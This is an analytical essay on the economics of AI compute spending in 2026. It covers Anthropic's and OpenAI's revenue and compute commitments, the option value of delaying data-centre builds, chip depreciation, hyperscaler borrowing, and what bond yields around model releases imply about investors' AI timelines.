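Anthropic's sales in 2026 exceeded even the tenfold path. Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $14 billion early in the year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026). The news site Forkast put it at $47 billion in May. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives about $71 billion for 30 September and $81 billion for 31 October. Steady tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have brought the run rate to about $68 billion by the end of October.

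By then growth had slowed. October's increase of 14 percent works out to roughly fivefold growth over a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, which is also roughly a fivefold annual rate. Anthropic now has to make the same choice with much larger sums. From $81 billion, another year of fivefold growth would lead to about $400 billion, and tenfold growth to $810 billion.

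Rapid growth left Anthropic short of chips. The company wrote in its S-1 that it had consistently operated where "customer demand exceeds available compute". Its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 came largely from orders it had placed 12 to 18 months earlier, when its revenue was between $1 billion and a few billion dollars a year. Anthropic hasn't published the value of the sales it lost. To fill gaps, it buys short-term compute, which typically costs more per unit.

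One sign of the shortage is the rise in revenue per dollar of compute, from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic reported its first operating profit. Amodei had told Patel that a developer chooses how much compute to buy before it knows demand, so it makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. A profitable quarter can therefore mean that the developer bought too little compute. Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

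The shortage was also partly Anthropic's choice. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic could have sold more by moving chips out of research, at the risk of a weaker next model.

Anthropic responded by buying much more computing capacity. Once all the capacity is delivered, the SpaceXAI contracts alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic's entire compute bill averaged about $1.9 billion a month in the second quarter, based on the quarterly figure of $5.6 billion in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

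Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were about $55 billion at the end of 2025 and grew nearly fivefold in the next six months, about as fast as its revenue. This fits a policy of ordering more as sales come in. By November its total commitments, now including leases, had reached about $900.9 billion. That figure covers more than the earlier ones, so it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic had become less cautious.

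About $451.6 billion of the total falls before the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year. At $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute, that spending would correspond to revenue of about $220 billion a year. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) similarly concludes that Anthropic must increase its annual revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending.

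A one-year delay would hurt Anthropic but not ruin it, though the company couldn't survive an indefinite one. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion, its committed spending would exceed revenue by about $25 billion a year. Partner fees and marketing, at their recent share of revenue, would widen the gap to about $40 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would cover the gap for about three years, or less after counting staff pay. Anthropic's orders are therefore far smaller, relative to its means, than the trillion-dollar purchase Amodei warned against.

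### OpenAI's larger plan

OpenAI has planned to spend more on compute by 2030, with less revenue. In February 2026, it gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion. In July, it raised the target to $750 billion by 2030, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of $856 billion, from an investor presentation the same month.

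OpenAI reportedly wanted the increase to give its models an edge while developers compete for scarce compute. More chips should let it train better models and serve more people, and the resulting revenue should pay for the chips. Anthropic's shortage lends this reasoning some support, since a developer with spare capacity can take customers a rival can't serve.

Revenue hasn't yet followed. OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its target, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). Investors had heard a figure of $70 billion in September, but OpenAI attributed the difference to how it had counted sales through partners.

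OpenAI plans to spend about 15 times its current annual revenue on compute by 2030, based on the $750 billion figure. Anthropic has committed to spend about 5.6 times its own current annual revenue over nearly the same period. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because OpenAI can revise its plan, while Anthropic's figure covers only the compute it has already agreed to buy, and it will probably need more.

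OpenAI's near-term plan requires less than tenfold growth. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cites The Information, OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027 while it burns another $40 billion in cash. If its annual revenue run rate starts that year at $50 billion and rises steadily, the rate must grow nearly fourfold by December to meet the revenue target. If the rate stays at $50 billion and OpenAI spends as planned, it will burn about $95 billion. OpenAI may struggle to raise that money from investors, who had committed only about $11 billion of the $30 billion it was seeking when Inc. Russia reported on the round in the autumn.

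Amodei said his impression was that some rivals hadn't "written down the spreadsheet". He offered no evidence, and as a competitor he has an interest in making the claim. OpenAI does have detailed projections. The more serious worry is that they leave little margin for a year like the one Amodei describes, in which the technology improves on schedule but customers take longer to pay.

### What waiting is worth

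A developer can also put off part of its order until it knows more. The benefit of delaying an irreversible decision in this way is called the option value of waiting. As an example with invented figures, a data centre costs 100 to build. It is worth 250 if AI arrives early, meaning that customers start paying at scale soon after the centre opens, and 60 if AI arrives late. A developer that waits a year learns which is true. If AI is early, the developer can still build, but the data centre is worth only 150 because it has missed some of the best business. If AI is late, the developer doesn't build.

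| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 250 − 100 = +150 | 60 − 100 = −40 |
| Wait | 150 − 100 = +50 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance of early arrival, building now is worth 150*p* − 40(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero when *p* is more than 40/190, or about 21 percent. Waiting is worth 50*p*, so building beats waiting only when

150*p* − 40(1 − *p*) > 50*p*,

which means that *p* must be more than 40/140, or about 29 percent.

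When the chance of revenue arriving in time is between 21 and 29 percent, building is profitable on average, but waiting is worth more. At 25 percent, building is worth 7.5 and waiting is worth 12.5. A developer would face that 25 percent chance if it saw a 50 percent chance of the capability within two years and a 50 percent chance of prompt revenue after that. So a developer can sincerely expect a country of geniuses in two years without ordering computing capacity as if it were certain. But Patel is right that outsiders can't tell from the orders alone whether a cautious developer expects AI itself to take a long time or only the revenue.

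Waiting to buy computing capacity is valuable only if the developer learns more about demand in the meantime. Anthropic learned a lot from its sales in 2026, but a developer that is just as uncertain about demand after a year's delay has lost the early business without gaining anything.

A contract that the developer can cancel offers some of the same protection without the delay. Suppose flexible terms cost an extra 10, which cuts the gain in the early case to 140, but limit the loss in the late case to 20. Building then beats waiting if the chance of early arrival exceeds 18 percent. The SpaceXAI contracts, which allow cancellation on 90 days' notice, are the clearest example among Anthropic's large purchases.

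### How rivalry changes the choice

In the interview, Amodei asked whether a developer gains much more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. Patel answered that it does if a competitor is buying $1 trillion. A rival that builds first may take the customers that a later data centre would have served. If this reduces the value of a late data centre from 150 to 120, it lowers the threshold for building now from 29 percent to about 24 percent. If a late data centre is worth no more than it costs, waiting has no value and the threshold falls to 21 percent.

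A developer that waits to build might also lose existing sales if AI arrives early. If that loss would be 60, the developer should build whenever the chance of early arrival is above 16 percent. At 18 percent, the developer loses money on average by building the data centre, but it would lose more by waiting.

Rivals also reduce the value of building, because they compete for the same customers. Suppose when two developers both build now, each data centre is worth 180 if AI arrives early and 40 if it arrives late. Suppose also that a developer that waits while the other builds can't build profitably later and loses 60 if AI arrives early. With a 35 percent chance of early arrival, one developer's average result is as follows.

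| | Rival builds now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer builds now | −11 | +26.5 |
| Developer waits | −21 | +17.5 |

Each developer does better by building, whatever the other does. So both build and lose 11 on average, when both could have gained 17.5 by waiting. With these figures, whenever the chance of early arrival is between 30 and 67 percent, both developers build even though both would do better by waiting. Within that range, a new forecast would change how much they gain or lose, but not what either of them orders.

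Amodei's projection for the industry somewhat resembles the case in which everyone builds. He estimated that companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, that this was roughly tripling each year, and that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that rate, the industry would reach around 300 gigawatts in 2029, at a cost of $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He expects enough revenue to support this, since he finds it hard to imagine that AI won't bring in trillions of dollars before 2030. If the revenue comes later, several developers could be in financial trouble at once, even if each had ordered less capacity than its most optimistic forecast implied.

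The trap depends on how much a developer loses by falling behind. If it lost nothing, a developer whose rival was building would do better to wait than to build and lose 11. Customers' behaviour in 2026 suggests that a developer can recover a lost lead. OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent after it launched GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s, according to data relayed by Freedom Bunker. Those swings followed the release of better or worse models, and a developer that lost customers in one quarter could win many of them back in the next.

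A lost lead in research could be harder to recover. As Mowshowitz reads its S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei argues that returns to research compute diminish, so spending 70 percent of a large budget on it instead of half would improve a model only slightly. But the gap between $300 billion and $1 trillion is much wider. By the formula Tadepalli borrowed from Ryan Greenblatt, a rival with 3.3 times the research compute and the same research labour would progress about 1.7 times as fast. If advances in AI speed up further AI research, a year at that pace might put the rival permanently ahead.

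Amodei replied to Patel that the rival might go bankrupt first. The developer that waited might then be able to rent the failed company's chips cheaply, a benefit that the table leaves out. But this only helps if the revenue comes late, because if it comes early, the rival can pay its bills and also has the better model.

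## How asset lives, debt and holding periods decide who can wait

An investor who forecasts AI correctly can still lose money if customers pay late, and the size of the loss depends first on how long the asset lasts.

Suppose investors require a return of 10 percent a year, their cost of capital. A dollar that arrives in *t* years is then worth 1/1.1^*t* dollars today. An asset that costs $100, lasts *L* years and earns *C* dollars a year after running costs breaks even when

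*C* × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1^2 + … + 1/1.1^*L*) = 100.

For a chip that lasts five years, the sum in brackets is 3.79, so the chip must earn about $26 a year. If customers arrive two years late, the first two terms drop out and the sum falls to 2.06. The chip must then earn $49 a year over its remaining three years, an increase of 84 percent. For a building or power line that lasts 30 years, the same delay lowers the sum only from 9.43 to 7.69 and raises the required income by 23 percent, from $10.60 to $13 a year.

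Customers who come late have no reason to pay 84 percent more, so the next table holds income fixed at $30 a year for the chip and $12 a year for the building. It shows what each $100 purchase turns out to be worth in today's money.

| Income starts | Five-year chip | 30-year building |
|---|---|---|
| On time | $114 | $113 |
| Two years late | $62 | $92 |
| Five years late | $0 | $68 |

Both purchases are profitable if the income starts on time. If it starts two years late, the chip's buyer loses 38 percent of the money invested.

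### How long a chip keeps earning

The five-year life in this example is in dispute. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life and record part of it each year as an expense called depreciation. Assuming a longer life lowers the annual expense and raises reported profit.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, accused the big technology companies of stretching these lives. Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge* recounts his objection that they write off chips over five or six years when Nvidia's product cycle is two or three. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Zonebourse's *Big Tech maquille-t-elle la facture de l'IA ?* (2026) reports that, on his figures, this would inflate Meta's profits by 20.8 percent and Oracle's by 26.9 percent by 2028.

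The companies also disagree with one another about how long servers last. Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) reports from Meta's accounts that this cut its depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion. Amazon shortened its assumed life from six years to five, which added $889 million to its expenses in nine months.

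A chip may keep earning money long after the next product cycle brings a better one to market. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects evidence that the hardware itself is durable. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch. In a research cluster with about 1,050 newer Nvidia chips, the operators replaced fewer than 1 percent a year.

The rent on an AI chip falls much faster than the chip wears out. Nvidia's A100 rented for $4.10 an hour in 2020 and for $1.02 to $1.58 six years later. Running it costs about $0.40 an hour, so the owner still makes money, but far less than at the start. The H100, its successor, rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. One-year contracts fell to $1.70 an hour by October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026 as capacity sold out.

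That recovery supports a remark by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. But the price rose because chips were scarce, and it would fall again if demand disappointed. Chips therefore stay valuable longest when AI demand arrives on time, so an investor who counts on both prompt customers and long chip lives is relying on timely demand for both.

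Falling rents also make a delay more expensive than the simple example suggests. Zeoli follows an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, and he assumes it will earn about $12,000 a year for three more. At a 10 percent cost of capital, that income was worth about $78,000 at the time of purchase. Without the first two years, the remaining income would have been worth about $33,000, less than the $40,000 the owner paid.

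Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says in response to Burry that better software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, replies that a working chip doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment earns enough. American accounting rules can also hide the cost of a delay. A company must write down equipment only if the total cash it expects from that equipment, not discounted for time, is less than the equipment's value in the accounts. A new $100 chip that will earn $35 a year for three years, starting two years late, passes this test because it will earn $105 in total. The present value of that income is only $72.

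### Where the comparison with railways and fibre fails

Investors can be right about a technology but wrong about its timing, as they were in earlier infrastructure booms. Britain's railway mania collapsed in 1847 and ruined thousands of investors. Telecoms companies spent roughly $500 billion on networks in the late 1990s, but only a few percent of the fibre laid in America was in use by 2001. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, though the network later filled with traffic. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) concludes that in each boom people overestimated how quickly demand would grow.

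Railway track and fibre lasted for decades, so people who bought them cheaply from bankrupt builders could still profit. In the example above, a 30-year building that stands idle for five years still has 25 years of income ahead, worth about $109 when the income begins, while a five-year chip left idle for as long has none. The Business Times concludes that investors could fare worse in AI than in earlier booms, because a chip may earn enough to cover its costs for only two to five years. Zeoli's rental data suggest that this range is too low at present, but a second owner of chips would still have far less time to profit than a second owner of fibre.

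Part of the spending does resemble investment in a railway. Companies replace the chips about every five years but finance the buildings over 15 to 40 years. After a crash, the buyer of an unfinished data centre would get the shell and the power supply, and could install the newest chips. The first owner's chips might have aged in a warehouse by then. Nadella warned in November 2025 that Microsoft could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. In the first half of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed about $200 billion of projects. An owner can therefore suffer the two-year delay in the example even when customers are waiting.

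The comparison with fibre understates current demand. Most of the fibre lay unused in 2001, whereas six-year-old chips were still being rented out in 2026. The largest builders have begun to borrow heavily, but they also have profitable businesses besides AI that could help them repay the debt.

### Capital expenditure and borrowing in 2026

At the end of October, the four largest spenders planned capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. The company plans in the table come from Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq-100 On Track For First Monthly Loss Since July* (2026). The analysts' forecasts come from the credit-rating agency Fitch, as reported in the German article *KI-Anleihen* (2026).

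| Company | Plan for 2026 | Analysts' consensus for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | $299 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $322 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | $205 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $212 billion |

The consensus for 2027 totals about $1.04 trillion, though Fitch expects somewhat less. UBS, which includes other companies in its count, forecasts $1 trillion for 2026, $1.4 trillion for 2027 and $1.5 trillion for 2028, Asianet Newsable (2026) reported on 2 November.

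Much of the expected growth in AI capital expenditure comes from more expensive memory chips. In a UBS breakdown from September, reported in Ekonomim's *UBS* (2026), spending on memory rises from $367 billion in 2026 to $923 billion in 2027, while all other AI capital expenditure falls from $631 billion to $525 billion. If that is right, buyers in 2027 will pay considerably more for each unit of computing capacity, and each unit will have to earn more to break even.

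In June, Bank of America expected capital expenditure to take up about 90 percent of operating cash flow at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in 2026, up from 65 percent in 2025, according to GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids* (2026). Alphabet and Meta both had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning that they spent more on operations and investment than they took in.

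S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* projects negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at all six companies it covers, including SpaceX, with no recovery until 2029. The projections are generally based on revenue growing faster from 2028. If customers came two years later, the companies would need to borrow for longer.

Counts of the bonds issued by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, differ widely. The Business Times puts their issuance in the first half of 2026 at $194 billion. CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026) reports the same figure from a Reuters analysis, but for only four companies, excluding Microsoft, and up to 7 July. For all five companies, Fitch counted about $277 billion by 11 November. Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record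 high* (2026) gives more than $370.7 billion by 4 November, using LSEG data, and neither account explains the difference. Even Fitch's lower total is more than two and a half times the $108 billion it counted for 2025.

Lenders are charging more for this money. In November, Meta sold a bond maturing in 2056 that pays 2.2 percentage points more than American government debt, about 0.9 points more than a similar Meta bond in April. Higher rates haven't deterred the borrowers. *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* (Vossos, 2026) reports that companies usually sell fewer bonds when yields rise, but in 2026 yields and sales rose together.

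### Who has to be paid, and when

A delay can bankrupt a company that has borrowed. Suppose a company buys the $100 chip with $20 of its own money and an $80 loan at 10 percent, repayable in equal instalments over five years. It owes about $21 a year. If the chip earns $30 a year from the start, the owner keeps about $9 a year on a $20 investment. If income starts two years late, the company owes about $42 before its first sale, more than twice what it put in. If it defaults after one year, the lender is owed $88 and can seize a chip whose future income is worth about $68.

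A cloud company with a large advertising or software business can make those payments from its other profits. A specialist compute provider usually can't, so the effect of a delay depends on who owns the chips.

| Investor | How long it can wait | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | Years, while its other businesses are profitable | Ageing chips and long leases |
| Debt-financed compute provider | Until its cash runs out | Loan payments, renewals and refinancing |
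| Lender against chips | Usually three to five years | The customer's ability to pay, and falling rents |
| Holder of long-dated bonds | Decades, if the borrower stays solvent | Higher interest rates and weaker credit |
| Venture fund | About ten years from launch | The price at which it can sell its stakes |
| Pension fund | Decades, apart from pensions due now | Whatever mix of bonds, shares and private funds it owns |
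| Shareholder | Indefinitely, unless they borrowed or need the cash | Share price, and dilution when companies issue shares |

Borrowing can be expensive for a specialist such as CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips and relies on debt. *KI-Anleihen* (2026) reports that the company's bond due in 2032, with a 9.625 percent coupon, fell to 74.9 percent of face value. A buyer at that price who received every payment would earn roughly 17 percent a year. If a company had to pay 17 percent on all its capital, the five-year chip would need to earn $31 a year instead of $26, or $62 if income started two years late.

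Lenders that take chips as collateral protect themselves by demanding early repayment. According to Zeoli, they usually tie the loan to a customer contract and are repaid within the contract's term, over three to five years. This moves the risk to the customer, often an AI developer that itself depends on new funding. Some lenders also agree to be repaid after others. National Herald's *Nasdaq slides as tech earnings deepen doubts over AI spending returns* describes one chip financing with an $18 billion junior portion, which rating agencies placed below investment grade.

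Hyperscalers' bonds run much longer. About 61 percent of the debt they issued in 2026 matures after more than seven years, and 28 percent after more than 20. Most of the chips bought with that debt will be retired by then, so repayment will depend on the rest of the company's business. The five companies and CoreWeave also have lease commitments, which Moody's put at $1.2 trillion in July, against $460 billion of direct debt, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Moodys says unprecedented AI spending threatens credit quality* (2026). More than $820 billion of those commitments were for leases that hadn't started.

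Venture funds have less time than their ten-year life suggests, because a fund that launched in 2018 should be returning money by about 2028. It can do well without waiting for transformative AI if it sells its shares to buyers who expect that AI to arrive, but the price depends on buyers' expectations at the time. Observer (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion during the autumn's fall in technology shares.

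### The October share falls and UBS's warning signs

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026 and ended the month 7.8 percent lower. An index of chipmakers fell more than 15 percent over the month. CoreWeave lost more than 38 percent in the month to 23 October. Alphabet lost over $700 billion of market value after its earnings missed forecasts and its free cash flow turned negative.

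Most other industries did well, with nine of the 11 sectors in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on course for gains just before the month ended. Investors worried about AI's cost and the timing of its profits, but some falls had separate causes. Intel published a weak forecast, and reports of progress by a Chinese competitor hurt shares in memory-chip makers.

The Nasdaq then fell more steeply, losing 5.52 percent on 5 November. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months* (2026) attributes the drop to fears that the Democrats, who had just won Congress, would restrict data centres. Chipmakers fell more than 12 percent, while Amazon and Alphabet each lost 2.2 percent. Limits on construction would cut sales of new chips but might make existing data centres more valuable. CoreWeave also owns capacity, yet it fell almost 10 percent, perhaps because its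 plans depend on building more.

The index was still 4.6 percent higher than at the start of the year, so someone who had bought in January could ignore the fall. But a buyer at the October peak who needed the money a month later lost more than 10 percent. Nvidia then reported revenue growth of 103 percent on 17 November, according to Mint's *The AI boom now runs on debt* (2026), too late for anyone who had already been forced to sell.

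UBS advised clients in early November to keep their AI investments but spread them more widely. It expects some projects to slip and some providers to merge, but not a general collapse in spending. It would suspect a turning point if AI developers' revenue growth slowed markedly, customers used less of the available cloud capacity, or falling AI prices failed to attract enough extra use. The evidence on revenue is mixed. Anthropic's sales were still growing quickly in October, but OpenAI's stalled during the autumn.

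UBS forecasts that spending growth will drop from about 40 percent in 2027 to 7 percent in 2028. That slowdown would be comfortable for a cloud company, which could begin to collect income on what it has built, but much harder for a chipmaker or lender whose plans assume another year of 40 percent growth.

### The case for staying invested

In response, bulls point first to demand. UBS wrote in October that demand had exceeded capacity "ahead of schedule", according to ANI's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027* (2026). Cloud revenue is also growing faster. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was up 103 percent from a year earlier, compared with 82 percent growth in the previous quarter. Growth rose from 43 to 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and from 47 to 62 percent at Oracle's cloud business.

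Most AI capital expenditure comes from companies that can survive a mistake. UBS attributes about 80 percent of it to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, and only 8 percent to specialist providers such as CoreWeave. Moody's says the first four have some of the strongest balance sheets in the world. According to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026), the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion.

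That comparison suggests they can repay their debt, but it leaves out depreciation, which Burry says they understate. Cloud growth is also weaker evidence of outside demand than it looks because, as Moody's points out, some of the hyperscalers' orders come from AI developers in which they have invested. Nvidia has likewise invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which fills data centres with Nvidia's chips, and it has agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell.

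The Business Times compares $60 billion to $70 billion of annual AI revenue at Microsoft and Amazon with about $400 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. This overstates the shortfall, because one year's revenue doesn't have to cover equipment that lasts several years. At a 10 percent cost of capital, $400 billion would have to earn $106 billion a year after running costs if it were all spent on five-year chips, or $42 billion if it were all spent on 30-year buildings. The true figure lies between the two and covers only one year's investment. The two companies can probably pay their debts even if that income is late, but their shareholders could still earn a poor return.

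### Which arrival date hurts which investor

If transformative AI takes five to ten years, most chips bought in 2026 will reach the end of their assumed lives before it arrives. Their owners won't necessarily lose money, because the chips already earn rental income from today's AI. The risk falls on anyone who paid a price or took on debt that makes sense only if demand grows much larger within the chips' assumed lives.

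Debt-financed providers would suffer first, followed by their shareholders and junior lenders. A venture fund that bought late in the boom might have to sell at a low price just before its forecast came true. The big cloud companies would write off chips and keep the buildings. An investor with cash could gain from the delay by buying unfinished data centres from failed builders.

Arrival within months would hurt other people if customers also started paying quickly. Shareholders and lenders would lose money on companies whose products AI replaces, and some of these companies are large investors in AI. Alphabet's search revenue, for example, grew more slowly in the third quarter even though the number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years, and UBS notes that Alphabet's AI search mode earns less. Anyone who had sold AI shares to wait for a crash would miss the gains.

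A very capable AI could help chip owners by finding profitable work for existing chips, or hurt them by finding ways to get the same results with much less computing. UBS says it would revise its spending forecasts if efficiency improved that sharply. Such a gain would do little harm to someone who has already earned back most of a chip's price, but much more to the owner of a data centre that opens in 2029, full of chips bought at 2027 prices.

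Even if the capability arrives early, that won't save a specialist provider whose customers take years to pay, unless a lender hears of the breakthrough and agrees to refinance the provider's loan.

If AI arrives early, holders of long bonds face a separate risk, because faster economic growth could push up interest rates. A 30-year bond with a 6 percent coupon loses about 22 percent of its value if the market rate rises from 6 to 8 percent. A pension fund may be hurt less than that figure suggests, because a higher rate also reduces the present value of the fixed pensions it has promised.

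## What bond and share prices say about timelines

If faster growth would push up interest rates, investors who expect it should already be demanding higher rates. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this link to infer what investors believe about AI. They argued that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates (rates after expected inflation), whether people expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that either short timelines were wrong or bonds were mispriced.

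### Why expected riches and expected extinction both raise rates

People save so that they can spend more later. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to go without today, and someone who expects to be dead has none. In both cases people save less and borrow more, so borrowers must offer a higher rate to attract the remaining savings. In its simplest form the rate is

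*r* = *ρ* + *σ* × *g* + *δ*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate on a safe loan, and *ρ* is impatience, the return people want for waiting even if they expect to be no richer. Consumption grows at an annual rate of *g*, and the annual risk of extinction is *δ*. Risk aversion, *σ*, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Economists often assume "log utility", which means *σ* is 1 and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

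With log utility, impatience of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent and no risk of extinction, a ten-year bond yields 3.0 percent. If everyone were certain of 30 percent growth, it would yield 31 percent. Real rates never exceeded 5 percent in the data Chow and colleagues examined.

Nobody is certain, so a more useful example gives AI a 20 percent chance. Suppose that growth might jump to 30 percent a year after the first five years. By year ten, people would then consume about five times as much as today (e^1.6), compared with 1.2 times as much without the jump (e^0.2). A bond that pays one dollar in year ten is worth the average value of that dollar across the two futures:

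price = e^−0.1 × (0.8 × e^−0.2 + 0.2 × e^−1.6) = 0.629.

That price corresponds to a yield of 4.6 percent. If we replace the growth with a 20 percent chance that humanity dies out within the ten years, the last term disappears, because a dollar is worth nothing to anyone in that future. The price then falls to 0.593 and the yield rises to 5.2 percent.

| Chance of the AI outcome | Yield if the outcome is 30% growth from year five | Yield if the outcome is extinction within ten years |
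|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 9.9% |

The yields in the growth column rise more slowly than average growth does. A 20 percent chance of the jump raises average growth over the ten years to 4.8 percent, which would normally mean a yield of 5.8 percent. The yield in the column is lower because the bond is most valuable to its owner in the futures where AI hasn't made them rich, and those futures largely determine its price.

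Chow and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 30-year bonds and actual forecasts. They estimated that a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise the 30-year real rate by 1.1 percentage points, and a 45 percent chance would raise it by about 3. A 50 percent chance within ten years would add 6.5 points, and a 50 percent chance within five years would add 13. Expectations about whether AI would be safe made little difference to these estimates.

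The 30-year real rate in America was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses 2.7 percent, alongside share prices from May 2026. The 1.1-point rise happens to match the model's figure for a 20 percent chance of arrival by 2043. But inflation, government borrowing and central-bank policy also move long-term rates, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole rise to AI. On this model, investors as a group still gave very little weight to arrival within five years.

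### How far the link can be trusted

The link between growth and interest rates has some support in the data. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, found that higher long-term rates on inflation-linked bonds in America, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth. Higher expected growth also went with higher rates in forecasters' surveys from 89 countries. No country in such data has grown by anything close to 30 percent a year, so applying the result to transformative AI means extrapolating a long way.

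The evidence on extinction comes from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner, but they don't establish any particular effect on interest rates.

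The formula can also overstate how much an AI boom would raise interest rates. If AI makes future consumption more uncertain, people save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate by ½ × *σ*² × the variance of growth. With log utility, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points a year lowers the rate by half a percentage point. Growth also has less effect on rates if people mainly care about being richer than their neighbours, or if AI keeps inventing new things worth saving for. None of these exceptions applies to expected extinction, which raises rates in every model in the paper. Low rates are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect extinction soon than that they don't expect a boom.

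### What happened to bonds when developers released new models

The level of interest rates reflects many things besides AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how rates on American government bonds moved around the release of major models. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

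Yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds fell around the model releases, although the simple formula implies that they should have risen if investors thought better AI meant faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. The average fall was more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls began 10 to 15 trading days before release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

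Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about the speed of AI progress from bad. They counted a release as good news if the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around it, which gave 17 good-news dates and 13 bad-news ones. Yields fell mainly around the good-news dates and hardly moved around the bad-news ones.

To check whether this could be chance, they compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In another test, they kept the release dates and shifted the whole series of bond yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the probability of seeing movements at least as extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

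| Test and window | All 30 dates | 17 good-news dates | 13 bad-news dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates, 15 trading days either side | 3.9% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| Random dates, 30 days either side | 13.2% | 4.0% | 74.4% |
| Shifted yields, 15 days either side | 8.0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Shifted yields, 30 days either side | 15.0% | 12.0% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the three weeks on either side of a release and weaker for the longer window. In a further test, yields tended to fall more when the Metaculus date moved earlier by more. A relationship that strong would occur by chance 0.3 percent of the time in the short window, but 44 percent of the time in the long one.

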